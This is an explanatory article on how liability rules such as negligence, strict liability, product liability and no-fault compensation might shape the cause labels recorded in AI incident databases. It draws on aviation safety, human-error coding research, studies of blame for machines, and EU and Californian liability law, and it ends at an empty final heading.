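# Liability rules and the cause labels in AI incident databases

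## What are AI incident databases, cause labels and liability rules?

An AI incident database collects records of events in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. A typical record lists the date, a short account of the event, the organisations that built and used the system, and the news stories or court papers on which the account is based. Many records also carry a cause label, which is any entry that indicates why the incident happened or whose action produced it. "Human error" is a cause label. A company's name in the field for the system's maker can also be one, if readers take it to mean that the company caused the harm.

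A liability rule is a legal rule that determines who must pay for a harm or be punished for it, and what proof is required. The companies, hospitals and workers who describe an incident often know that such a rule could cost them money or end their careers. This knowledge plausibly affects how they describe the incident, and so which cause label it receives. For AI records this is a hypothesis, and testing it requires distinguishing several things that people often call "the cause".

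### From aviation to AI

AI researchers borrowed the incident database from aviation. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, complained that companies kept repeating one another's failures because nobody in AI kept a shared record of them, as commercial aviation does. Aviation separates accidents, which involve loss of life or substantial damage, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns crew members. Expert investigators examine both the technology and the people, and their reports go into a searchable database. McGregor reports that deaths per passenger mile fell 81-fold after 1970 and partly credits this self-examination, though the figure alone doesn't show how much it contributed.

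The AI version, McGregor's AI Incident Database (AIID), started with much less information. It had no investigators, so it collected articles from the popular, trade and academic press and grouped all the articles on one event under one number. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, started with 18 articles. McGregor thought it useful to keep several accounts, since people disagreed about how much technology and human factors had each contributed to the crashes. The early incidents had no titles, partly because the project's corporate and non-profit participants would have struggled to agree on them.

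The AIID now belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, which was set up to run it, and human editors maintain its entries, according to the AI Incident Database's *About* page. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public-interest collection, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy, runs its own monitor, which uses language models to find incidents in world news coverage and summarise them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the organisation does not independently verify the articles. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language-model pipeline to sort about 1,600 incidents, all from the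 AIID, by risk, cause, harm and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* cautions that nobody has yet completed a systematic check of the results.

These collections are not fully independent of one another. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that the AIID and AIAAIC both draw mainly on news and trade media. The OECD monitor also draws on news, and the MIT tracker draws on the AIID. If the collections agree about a cause, it may only be because the same reporters supplied it.

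*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". Under the guide, AIID editors should record public allegations without ruling on every factual claim. A system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one, and Atherton and McGregor warn against reading "implicated" as proof of a technical defect or of unlawful conduct by the developer. "Developer" here means the person or organisation that built or supplied the system, and "deployer" means the person or organisation that chose, operated or used it in the setting where the harm occurred.

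### Four liability rules and one wrong dose

An invented case illustrates the legal terms. A nurse on a busy night shift asks the hospital's AI system how much of a drug to give. The software reads the patient's weight in pounds as kilograms and suggests a little over twice the right dose. The hospital has told its staff that the system is more accurate than calculating doses by hand, and last year it dropped its rule that a second nurse must check each dose. The nurse gives the suggested dose, and the patient suffers a lasting injury. The software company is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and the nurse is the operator, meaning the individual who was working with the system at the time.

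The liability rule determines what the patient would have to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, gives the usual American definitions of negligence, strict liability and product liability. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes the no-fault alternative.

- Negligence makes people pay when they owed someone a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused an injury. The patient might argue that a careful nurse would have noticed the doubled dose, or that a careful hospital would have kept the second check.
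- Strict liability makes a party pay for a harm however careful that party was. If a law put strict liability on hospitals for the AI systems they run, the patient would have to show that the system's suggestion caused the injury, and the hospital could not defend itself by proving that it had tested the software thoroughly.
- Product liability lets a person whom a defective product has injured recover money from its commercial seller, and American law treats it as a prominent kind of strict liability. The patient would have to show that the software was a product, that it was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused the injury, but could leave the programmers' carefulness out of it.
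- No-fault compensation pays injured people from a common scheme, without a lawsuit and without proof that anyone did wrong. In New Zealand the patient could not sue for damages and would instead claim for a "treatment injury", which is roughly an injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment.

Strict liability and no-fault compensation are easy to confuse because neither requires proof of carelessness. Strict liability still requires a defendant and a causal link between the injury and something the defendant did, ran or sold. A no-fault scheme requires only that the injury fall within its terms, although Holm and colleagues point out that deciding which outcomes count as unexpected brings back something close to a test of causation. The same injured patient would therefore look for evidence about the nurse's attention under negligence, the software's design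 under strict liability, and what normally happens to people who receive the drug under a no-fault scheme.

### Four questions that people merge

Ask what caused the patient's injury and different people will answer different questions.

One is what contributed to the harm. The software confused two units, the hospital had dropped the second check and encouraged staff to trust the system, the shift was busy, and the nurse did not recalculate. Holm and colleagues describe a similar case in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department follows an AI system's advice on chest pain. She has been told, and believes, that the system diagnoses better than the average cardiologist. It gives the wrong condition a 76 per cent likelihood and recommends a treatment that is dangerous for the condition the patient has. In one sense the doctor made the error, but her working conditions and her department's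 instructions set her up to make it. Such errors reflect what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026), a simulation study of how nurses rely on such tools, cites systematic reviews that link over-reliance to task complexity, cognitive load and the effort of verification.

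A record is much shorter than the list of contributors, so whoever writes it has to choose which to name as the cause. "Nurse gave wrong dose" would be a true entry, and so would "AI system miscalculated dose". Official forms do not remove this choice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD's proposed reporting framework offers categories such as over-reliance and human error, and also lets reporters describe failures of the data, the model or the system. The nurse's case fits several of these options.

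Fault is a judgement of someone's conduct against a standard. A person can contribute to a harm without being at fault, as the nurse did if any reasonably careful nurse would have trusted the system that night. The hospital may also have been careless in skipping a training course without contributing to this injury, if the course would have changed nothing. People disagree about how to set the standard. Holm and colleagues accept that on ordinary negligence principles their junior doctor is negligent if a specialist would have decided correctly. They also think that clinicians who over-rely on a system they rightly believe to be better than themselves are in most cases not negligent. *NAVIGATE-AI Nursing Framework* (2026), a review of bedside AI, similarly advises managers to ensure that nurses are not solely accountable for a system's limitations.

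The person or organization that must pay may not be the one that caused the harm or was at fault. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer may be liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, so the nurse could be at fault and the hospital could have to pay. Under strict liability, the payer may not have been careless. Under a no-fault scheme, the money comes from people who had no connection with the event. New Zealand, for example, pays for treatment injuries from a levy on earners and general taxation. When an AI tool only advises, most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026), and a negligent doctor's hospital may also be sued.

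### Liability distortion

The hypothesis about AI records concerns a link between the last of these questions and the label: whether the rule about who must pay changes what the record names as the cause. Liability distortion is a difference in cause labels that comes from the liability rule while the events stay the same. The test is a comparison. Hold the events fixed, change only the rule, and see whether the label changes. In symbols, if L(e, r) is the label that event e gets under rule r, there is distortion between rules r₁ and r₂ when

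L(e, r₁) ≠ L(e, r₂).

The nurse's case could happen in two countries with the same software, shift and dose but different liability rules. In the first, the patient gets money only by proving that a clinician was negligent, and the recorded cause is "nurse failed to verify dose". In the second, a no-fault scheme pays, and the recorded cause is "software confused units; no second check". That difference would be liability distortion. If both records gave the cause as "nurse failed to verify dose", there would be no liability distortion, even though the entry leaves out most of what a safety engineer would want to know. The omission would need another explanation, perhaps that the nurse's action came last and was the easiest to see. A difference between the labels also doesn't show which one is better. Staff in the second country might have left out real carelessness by the nurse because nobody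 needed to establish it.

Holding the events fixed is the hardest part, because liability rules are supposed to change behaviour. Holm and colleagues report a standard objection to no-fault compensation, that it weakens the deterrent effect of negligence lawsuits. A hospital that fears a lawsuit may keep its second check, and then the accidents that still happen there have different causes. Supporters of no-fault schemes also expect them to make staff more willing to report errors, which would change which events get recorded. A gap between two countries' statistics could therefore reflect different accidents, different reporting or different labelling, and only the difference in labelling counts as distortion.

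Nobody can observe one event under two rules, so one option is to compare similar events before and after a change in the law. New Zealand's compensation scheme began in 1974. From 1992, patients with medical injuries had to demonstrate "medical error" to receive compensation, and in 2005 the country dropped that requirement. The effects that Holm and colleagues mention are wider access to compensation and higher costs. A researcher would need to check whether hospital staff also described similar injuries differently afterwards.

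### When the label and the law agree

Finding records in which the label names whoever was legally answerable would prove very little without the comparison, because courts and safety investigators often respond to the same facts. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must normally show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's breach of duty, and in a product case, that the defect actually caused it. Atherton and McGregor give AIID editors a similar but-for question. If the software confused pounds with kilograms, a court applying product liability may hold the developer liable, and an engineer with no stake in the matter would also write "software error" because that label is accurate.

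The overlap is limited because a plaintiff in a negligence case must also show proximate cause, meaning that the connection between breach and injury was direct enough "as a matter of public policy", in the words of the Congressional Research Service. A contributor too remote to be held liable can still matter a great deal to anyone trying to prevent a similar incident. A label that follows the legal result could therefore be accurate but incomplete. Calling that distortion would still require reason to think that a different liability rule would have produced a different label.

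### Who acts on the labels

People use cause labels to decide what to fix. If the wrong dose is recorded as "nurse error", the hospital may retrain its nurses while the confusion over units remains at every other hospital with the same software. If it is recorded only as "software error", the company may correct the units, but the hospital may not add a second check to catch other mistakes.

Engineers were among McGregor's intended readers from the start. In one of the paper's examples, a woman in China was shamed for jaywalking because an image recognition system detected her picture on the side of a bus. An engineer working on self-driving cars could learn from this incident to test how a vision system handles pictures of people. An entry that blamed the incident entirely on careless traffic officials would have given that engineer no reason to add the test.

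Regulators look at many records together. The OECD presents its AI incident monitor as real-time evidence for policy and regulatory decisions, including evidence about which types of AI system cause real risks. Regulators who see many operator errors are likely to consider training requirements, while those who see many design defects are likely to consider duties on developers. If the liability rule has shifted cases from one label to the other, the regulator may write rules for the wrong people.

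*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident reports, alongside preventing repeats of past harms. A liability insurer pays what the law makes its customers pay, so a label that follows legal liability might work quite well for pricing next year's claims, even if it misleads an engineer trying to prevent those harms.

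## Why can one accident have several correct causes?

Accidents in complex systems usually require several things to go wrong together. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, summarises research on disasters that finds each contributing failure is necessary and only the combination is enough to produce the accident. If five failures were each necessary, preventing any one of them would have prevented the accident, so each is a correct cause. A record with room for one cause has to leave out the other four. People have reasons unrelated to lawsuits for naming the operator as the cause, and anyone checking whether liability distorts the labels has to allow for those reasons first.

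### Three labels for one tank of spoiled milk

A dairy in Israel provides a case simple enough to follow from end to end. It stores incoming milk in 30 large containers. When a container's sensor signals that the milk has run out, an operator in the control room presses a button that starts an automatic wash. About once a month a sensor fails and reports that a full container is empty. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, built a scenario around this fault:

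1. An electrical short stops a sensor from detecting milk.
2. The control system reports the container as empty, although the shift supervisor filled it half an hour ago.
3. The supervisor is away on another necessary task, so the operator sees the alert alone on a busy morning.
4. The operator immediately presses the button.
5. The system pumps detergent into the milk.
6. Five minutes later a production worker rushes in to report the mistake. The dairy throws away about 2,000 litres, a loss of 10,000 shekels.

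An investigator starts with the spoiled milk and works backwards, asking at each step why it happened. The questions have no natural end, since behind the short circuit there is a maintenance schedule and behind the schedule there is a budget. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that the causes people identify after an accident therefore depend on a pragmatic "stop-rule" for ending the analysis (Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*). A stop rule is the explicit or tacit rule by which an investigator stops tracing causes further back. Three plausible rules give three labels for the milk:

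- *Stop at the last person who could have acted differently.* The investigator gets no further than the button and writes "operator washed a full container".
- *Stop at the first part that did not work as designed.* The operator responded to the alert in the usual way, so the investigator continues back to the short circuit and writes "sensor failure".
- *Stop at something the dairy could change to prevent a repeat.* Replacing this sensor won't help much if another fails next month. The investigator continues to the way the process is set up and writes "no second check on a sensor with a known fault".

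The three investigators could agree about every event in the list, and all three labels are true. Depending on the label, the dairy would retrain the operator, replace a sensor, or add something like a software check on when each container was last filled.

### Why the search tends to stop at the operator

Woods and Cook think that most searches for a cause end with the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. One of their examples is a series of military aircraft crashes in the 1940s. Investigators blamed pilot error because other pilots flew the same aircraft successfully and the instruments had shown the crashed pilots what they needed to know. In 1947 the psychologists Fitts and Jones studied the cockpits instead. They found that the layout of the displays and controls led pilots to misread instruments or operate the wrong control fairly often, especially under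 pressure, though the pilots usually noticed and recovered. "Pilot error" was a true description of the crashes, but the remedy that worked was to redesign the panel.

Hindsight makes an operator's conduct look worse than it would have looked beforehand. Woods and Cook describe the method that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced in 1975 to study hindsight. Participants read about an event, and some are also told how it turned out. Different participants are told different outcomes, so the results can't be explained by one outcome actually being likelier. Everyone then estimates the probability of each possible outcome, and the informed participants are asked to answer as if they did not know the result. They still rate the outcome they were given as more likely than uninformed participants do, even after a warning about the effect. People also overestimate what others knew in advance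 and misremember what they knew themselves.

A related effect, outcome bias, occurs when people judge the quality of a decision by its outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave anaesthesiologists descriptions of identical care with either a bad or a neutral outcome. According to Woods and Cook, the anaesthesiologists consistently rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad and as up to standard when it was neutral. An incident database is exposed to both effects, since most of its entries exist only because something went badly.

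Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, looked for hindsight in real investigations. His main example is the airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The official report attributed the crew's mistakes partly to haste, citing remarks such as the captain's request to "keep the speed up in the descent". Dekker objects that the investigators collected these remarks from more than half an hour of flight and joined them into a story that the crew had not experienced. Boeing, the manufacturer, listed the instruments that would have shown the crew that the aircraft was turning the wrong way. Dekker answers that data can be physically available without being observable to someone busy with several other tasks. He treats Boeing's list as a standard response to accidents, but Boeing also had a stake in the explanation. The example cannot separate hindsight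 from self-interest, because both would produce the same list.

Dekker contrasts an "old view", in which human error causes accidents, with a "new view", in which error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system and itself needs explaining. He accepts that asking what people could have done differently may help find countermeasures, but he objects to using the answer as an explanation, because it doesn't show why the crew acted as they did. His argument rests on passages he chose from accident reports, so it shows how hindsight can enter an investigation but not how often it does.

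Official instructions also affect where investigators look. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual embodied an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used complex linear models, in which chains of causes lead to the accident, and they generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The paper concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions it started with. Those causes then typically become the list of specific problems to fix. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, has similarly warned that accident models are rarely visible or explicitly recognised. Because the study examined manuals, its results concern what investigators are told to look for, and investigators may depart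 from those instructions.

### The case for coding human error

Safety agencies still need to count causes across accidents. A regulator cannot tell whether fatigue is becoming more common from a thousand careful narratives that each use their own vocabulary. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000) makes this argument and calls for a general framework of human error that agencies can use to design investigations and restructure their accident databases. The resulting system, HFACS, comes from the US military. According to *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001), it covers error at all levels of a system, which partly answers the complaint that error codes blame operators.

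HFACS has 19 categories on four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. A coder could record the dairy operator's choice as a "decision error", the false alert under "technological environment", and the monthly sensor fault as "failed to correct a known problem". One record would then contain all three dairy labels. However, HFACS has no category for the company that designed the equipment, a gap that matters for AI. A coder who thinks the sensor's manufacturer caused the loss has to use a category about the user's surroundings or purchasing decisions.

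Codes are only useful if different coders assign the same ones. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, gave 125 people similar training and asked them to sort 95 causal factors from real accident and incident reports. She measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.79 for the four HFACS levels and 0.67 for the 19 categories. It was 0.82 for "physical environment" but only 0.46 for "decision error", and nine of the 19 categories were unreliable by one common standard. For one factor, 40 per cent of the coders chose "decision error", which attributes the cause to the individual, and 22 per cent chose "supervisory violation", which attributes it to the supervisor.

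Trained coders agree fairly well about whether a factor belongs to the operator, the supervisor or the organisation. But other people had already written the reports and extracted the 95 factors that Ergai's coders classified. If the original investigator had stopped tracing causes at the operator, the coders would have agreed quite reliably that the factor was an unsafe act. Coders can agree closely and still share a bias, and they can't classify causes that nobody wrote down.

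Researchers dispute how general these results are. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Wiegmann and Shappell helped create HFACS, and Shappell also co-supervised Ergai's dissertation. Burnham (2017), writing from the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that the review misrepresented three of the papers. Those three tested a military version with about 150 finer codes, and their overall agreement was high largely because coders agreed that most codes clearly did not apply. Burnham also wrote that the Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because the military version was unreliable. Shappell answered that the finer codes are not part of HFACS, and that some of the studies used untrained coders or asked coders to find the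 causal factors themselves before classifying them.

Shappell's last point may be fair to HFACS, but it is a problem for AI incident databases, whose editors start with news stories and have to do both jobs. Expertise may not solve this problem. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, had military air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists read 14 incident reports and code the findings. Agreement on the categories was similarly low in both groups.

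*State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, concludes that the concept of human error has been useful but that researchers should now focus on how systems fail. The evidence suggests that human-error codes can support coarse counts, but that fine distinctions between categories are too unstable to rely on much. If the share of "decision errors" differs slightly between two countries, ordinary disagreement between coders would be enough to explain the difference, without any effect from liability law.

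### How law and ordinary judgement pick one cause

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that lawyers pick out a cause much as other people do, by separating causes from mere conditions. A house fire needs oxygen, but people call the dropped match the cause because oxygen is always there. Causes are typically abnormal events or voluntary human actions. People also tend to stop looking for earlier causes once they find a free and informed action, so they don't trace a deliberate arson back to the shop that sold the matches.

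This stop rule favours naming the operator only if the operator's action was informed. The dairy operator believed the container was empty because the control system reported it as empty. On Hart and Honoré's account, an action based on such a mistake is not fully voluntary, so the search for a cause may continue past it to the sensor. Legal principle therefore gives less support than it first seems to for a label that names only a misinformed operator.

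Experiments have found that ordinary people tend to see whoever broke a rule as the cause. In a study by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. The receptionist later has no pen to take down an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had, although each had taken one pen. The psychologist Mark Alicke found that a driver's motives have a similar effect. Participants saw a speeding driver as more of a cause of the same crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents.

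Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe explain this habit more charitably. People use the word "cause" partly to pick out what should be changed, and it often makes sense to change the thing that departed from the norm. The habit works less well if the norm itself is the problem. If a hospital orders its nurses to check every dose by hand but gives them no time to do it, they will break the norm, and the next wrong dose can be blamed on a skipped check.

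Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested how people judge blame and causation when one of the possible causes is a machine. In their main study, 786 Americans recruited online read about cars with two drivers, a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated, on 100-point scales, how much each driver was to blame for killing a pedestrian and how much each had caused the death. Results for the two questions did not differ significantly, so Awad and colleagues combined them.

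When only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed, that driver scored between 81 and 87 and the other between 16 and 22. It made no significant difference whether the mistaken driver was human. This is the norm-breaking effect again, and it is large. A different pattern appeared when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in:

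| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The machine did the same thing in each role, but participants gave it a lower rating if a human shared control, while the human's rating hardly changed. A second study, with 779 participants, found the same reduction relative to a fully self-driving car. That car scored 76 for failing to avoid the pedestrian, against 60 for a machine with a human backup and 49 for a machine backing up a human. Passengers in the fully self-driving car, who could do nothing, still scored 33. Participants in the first two studies rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the result. The difference between humans and machines disappeared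 in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five.

These experiments did not vary the liability rule, and the participants had no money at stake. A record that lists the human as a cause and omits the machine could therefore reflect how its author thinks about machines. Awad and colleagues expect jurors to think the same way and to assign too little blame to manufacturers when the human and the machine both make mistakes. If they are right, the same intuition could lead the law and the label to match without either influencing the other.

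It is less clear whether trained coders would share the participants' bias. The participants were members of the public reading short invented stories, whereas coders have definitions, training and often a much fuller report. Still, the anaesthesiologists' reviews suggest that expertise does not remove every bias. Ergai measured whether coders agreed with one another, not whether they discount a machine's role, and Awad and colleagues tested no professional investigators. A direct test would give trained coders two versions of one incident report, differing only in whether a human or a machine performs the backup role. The public's bias matters for AI databases even if coders don't share it, because journalists and witnesses supply much of the material. After a fatal crash in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot, for example, press coverage concentrated on a rumour that the driver had been watching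 a film. Awad and colleagues note that investigators found no evidence for it.

### How much did the operator contribute?

This leaves open whether the operator in a given case contributed much. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a way to calculate the operator's contribution, based on how well someone could predict the operator's actions from the machine's output alone. If the prediction is perfect, the operator has added nothing of their own.

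The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For an action X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

It is zero if the action is certain and, for a choice between two actions, reaches a maximum of 1 if both are equally likely. Let Y be the machine's classification, such as "empty" or "not empty". H(X | Y) is then the uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once Y is known. For an operator who responds to a simple alert, and whose choice the system then carries out, the measure is

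Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together. The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that a machine recommends each of two actions half the time and that the operator follows it in nine cases out of ten, whichever action it recommends. H(X) is then 1, H(X | Y) is about 0.47, and the operator's share is 47 per cent. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent, so the number measures independence from the machine and has nothing to do with skill.

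In the dairy the operator's share is zero. Douer and colleagues calculated that 99.975 per cent of the "empty" alerts are true. Operators estimated that their memory of which containers are full is right about 90 per cent of the time. An operator who suspects a false alert should therefore still put the probability that the container is empty at 99.8 per cent. Leaving the control room to look takes 15 minutes and costs the dairy about 750 shekels in delay, while washing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The expected cost of obeying a suspicious alert is therefore about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking it, so the best policy is to obey every alert. Under that policy Y determines X, so H(X | Y) = 0 and Resp = 0.

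Douer and colleagues showed the scenario to five employees of one dairy. A control-room operator gave the operator in the story little responsibility, while the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker considered that operator more or less fully responsible. In another version, the operator doubts an alert, goes to check, and finds that the alert was right. Three of the five held the operator responsible for the resulting 15-minute delay. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal, but the answers illustrate how an operator can be blamed both for trusting a machine and for checking it. Douer and Meyer connect such cases with the "moral crumple zone", a term for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails.

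The four critics may still have been right. ResQu gives an average over many alerts, and it assumes that the system's behaviour is stable over time and that the operator knows how reliable the machine is. The supervisor was talking about one morning. He pointed out that the operator could have called him back to consult, which might have saved the milk, since the supervisor had filled the container himself half an hour earlier. Douer and Meyer describe an older model that suits questions about a single event. It gives a person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. The operator's action already made the difference, because without it nobody would have washed the container, so N is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 1.

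The same button press gets the lowest possible score under one model and the highest under the other, and both calculations are correct. An AI incident record usually describes a single event and seldom includes how often the system had been right before. Readers can tell that the operator's action made a difference, but they generally lack the figures that could show that obeying the system was the sensible policy.

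## How could a liability rule change a cause label?

A liability rule can affect a cause label only if someone who helps produce the label stands to gain or lose under the rule. Who stands to gain or lose depends on who is liable for harm from AI, and in Europe that changes on 9 December 2026.

### Who is answerable for AI harm

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software as a product, which makes it subject to strict liability for defects. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The original text read "after 9 December", which seems to have left products launched on that day under neither law. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to 8 December.

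Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Germany's new rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria will probably be late. Its government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The directive makes the manufacturer liable. A company that sells someone else's software under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and so does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. In the invented case of the wrong dose, the patient could therefore claim against the software company but normally not against the hospital. Several presumptions would help the patient prove the defect and its link to the injury. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds,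 or if the software obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear losses from its AI agent.

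National law still governs negligence claims against the hospital or the nurse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to adapt such national rules to AI. It formally withdrew the proposal in a notice of 6 October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the existing AI Act was enough. In *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Soares (2026) describes critics' concern that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims, who may still struggle to prove fault and causation.

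California took a narrower step with Assembly Bill 316, which became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of others.

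The two laws give a developer different reasons to mention the nurse. In California, evidence of the nurse's carelessness may reduce the developer's share of the blame. Under the European directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although national law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the hospital. Blaming the nurse would help the manufacturer defend against the patient's claim only if it persuaded the court that the software was not defective or had not caused the injury. If liability affects labels, "nurse error" should appear more often in American developers' accounts of such incidents than in European developers' accounts.

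### Reports that nobody writes

The developer's engineers often know the most about why an AI system failed, but they may have good reason not to write it down. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that liability is why companies have shared so few incidents in the eight years since work on the AI Incident Database began. Recording an incident means recording a harm, and a person who sues for damages has to establish a harm. A frank account of the causes could reach that person's lawyers through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can make a party hand over internal documents.

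McGregor thinks recent cases have increased the risk. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits had been awaiting the result. Character.AI settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. Many companies still collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor's diagnosis is informed by discussions of incident data with researchers and governments on six continents, but the post includes no measurements. Embarrassment, cost and trade secrets could also keep companies quiet.

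Researchers have studied the same problem more closely in cybersecurity. After a break-in, a company usually hires outside investigators to find out how the attackers got in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. American law protects from disclosure confidential communications made for legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit (work-product immunity). Companies therefore often let their lawyers hire the investigators. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, reported that outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020.

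The lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and restricted which of the client's staff could talk to the investigators or see their conclusions. The lawyers frequently refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. Increasingly, they asked investigators not to write a final report.

Many courts ask whether a document would have existed in much the same form without the prospect of a lawsuit. A report that engineers need to prevent the next break-in would have existed anyway, so it gets little protection from disclosure. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer, tried to withhold security audits from before its 2015 breach, but the court ruled that they were normal business functions and that a lawyer's supervision did not make them confidential. The report a company would learn the most from may therefore be the easiest for a plaintiff to obtain.

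One episode resembles the before-and-after comparison needed to test the liability hypothesis. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports that after a federal court ordered a breached company to give plaintiffs its investigators' report, lawyers responded by limiting written reports further. Lawyers still have that incentive, because courts have "increasingly chipped away" at the protection of such reports, according to Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026).

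Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They didn't record the interviews, but they took notes and sent participants a summary to correct. They also mention a more cynical explanation, that secrecy helps lawyers keep control of profitable work. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, also draws on 69 interviews, so it adds little independent confirmation.

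The study concerns missing documents, so applying it to cause labels requires a further inference. In the wrong-dose case, the nurse's action is in the patient's chart, while the evidence that the software confused pounds with kilograms is in the company's code and bug reports. If nobody at the company writes that evidence up, the editor of an incident database may see only the chart, and "Nurse gave wrong dose" would then be the best-supported label. The inference is plausible, but cybersecurity is an imperfect guide here because a break-in already has an obvious outside culprit.

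European companies might gain less from silence, since a court must presume a defect if a company withholds relevant evidence. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has, so it doesn't cover a report that the company never wrote. The patient would then have to rely on another presumption, such as the one for technically complex cases.

### Wording for a future court

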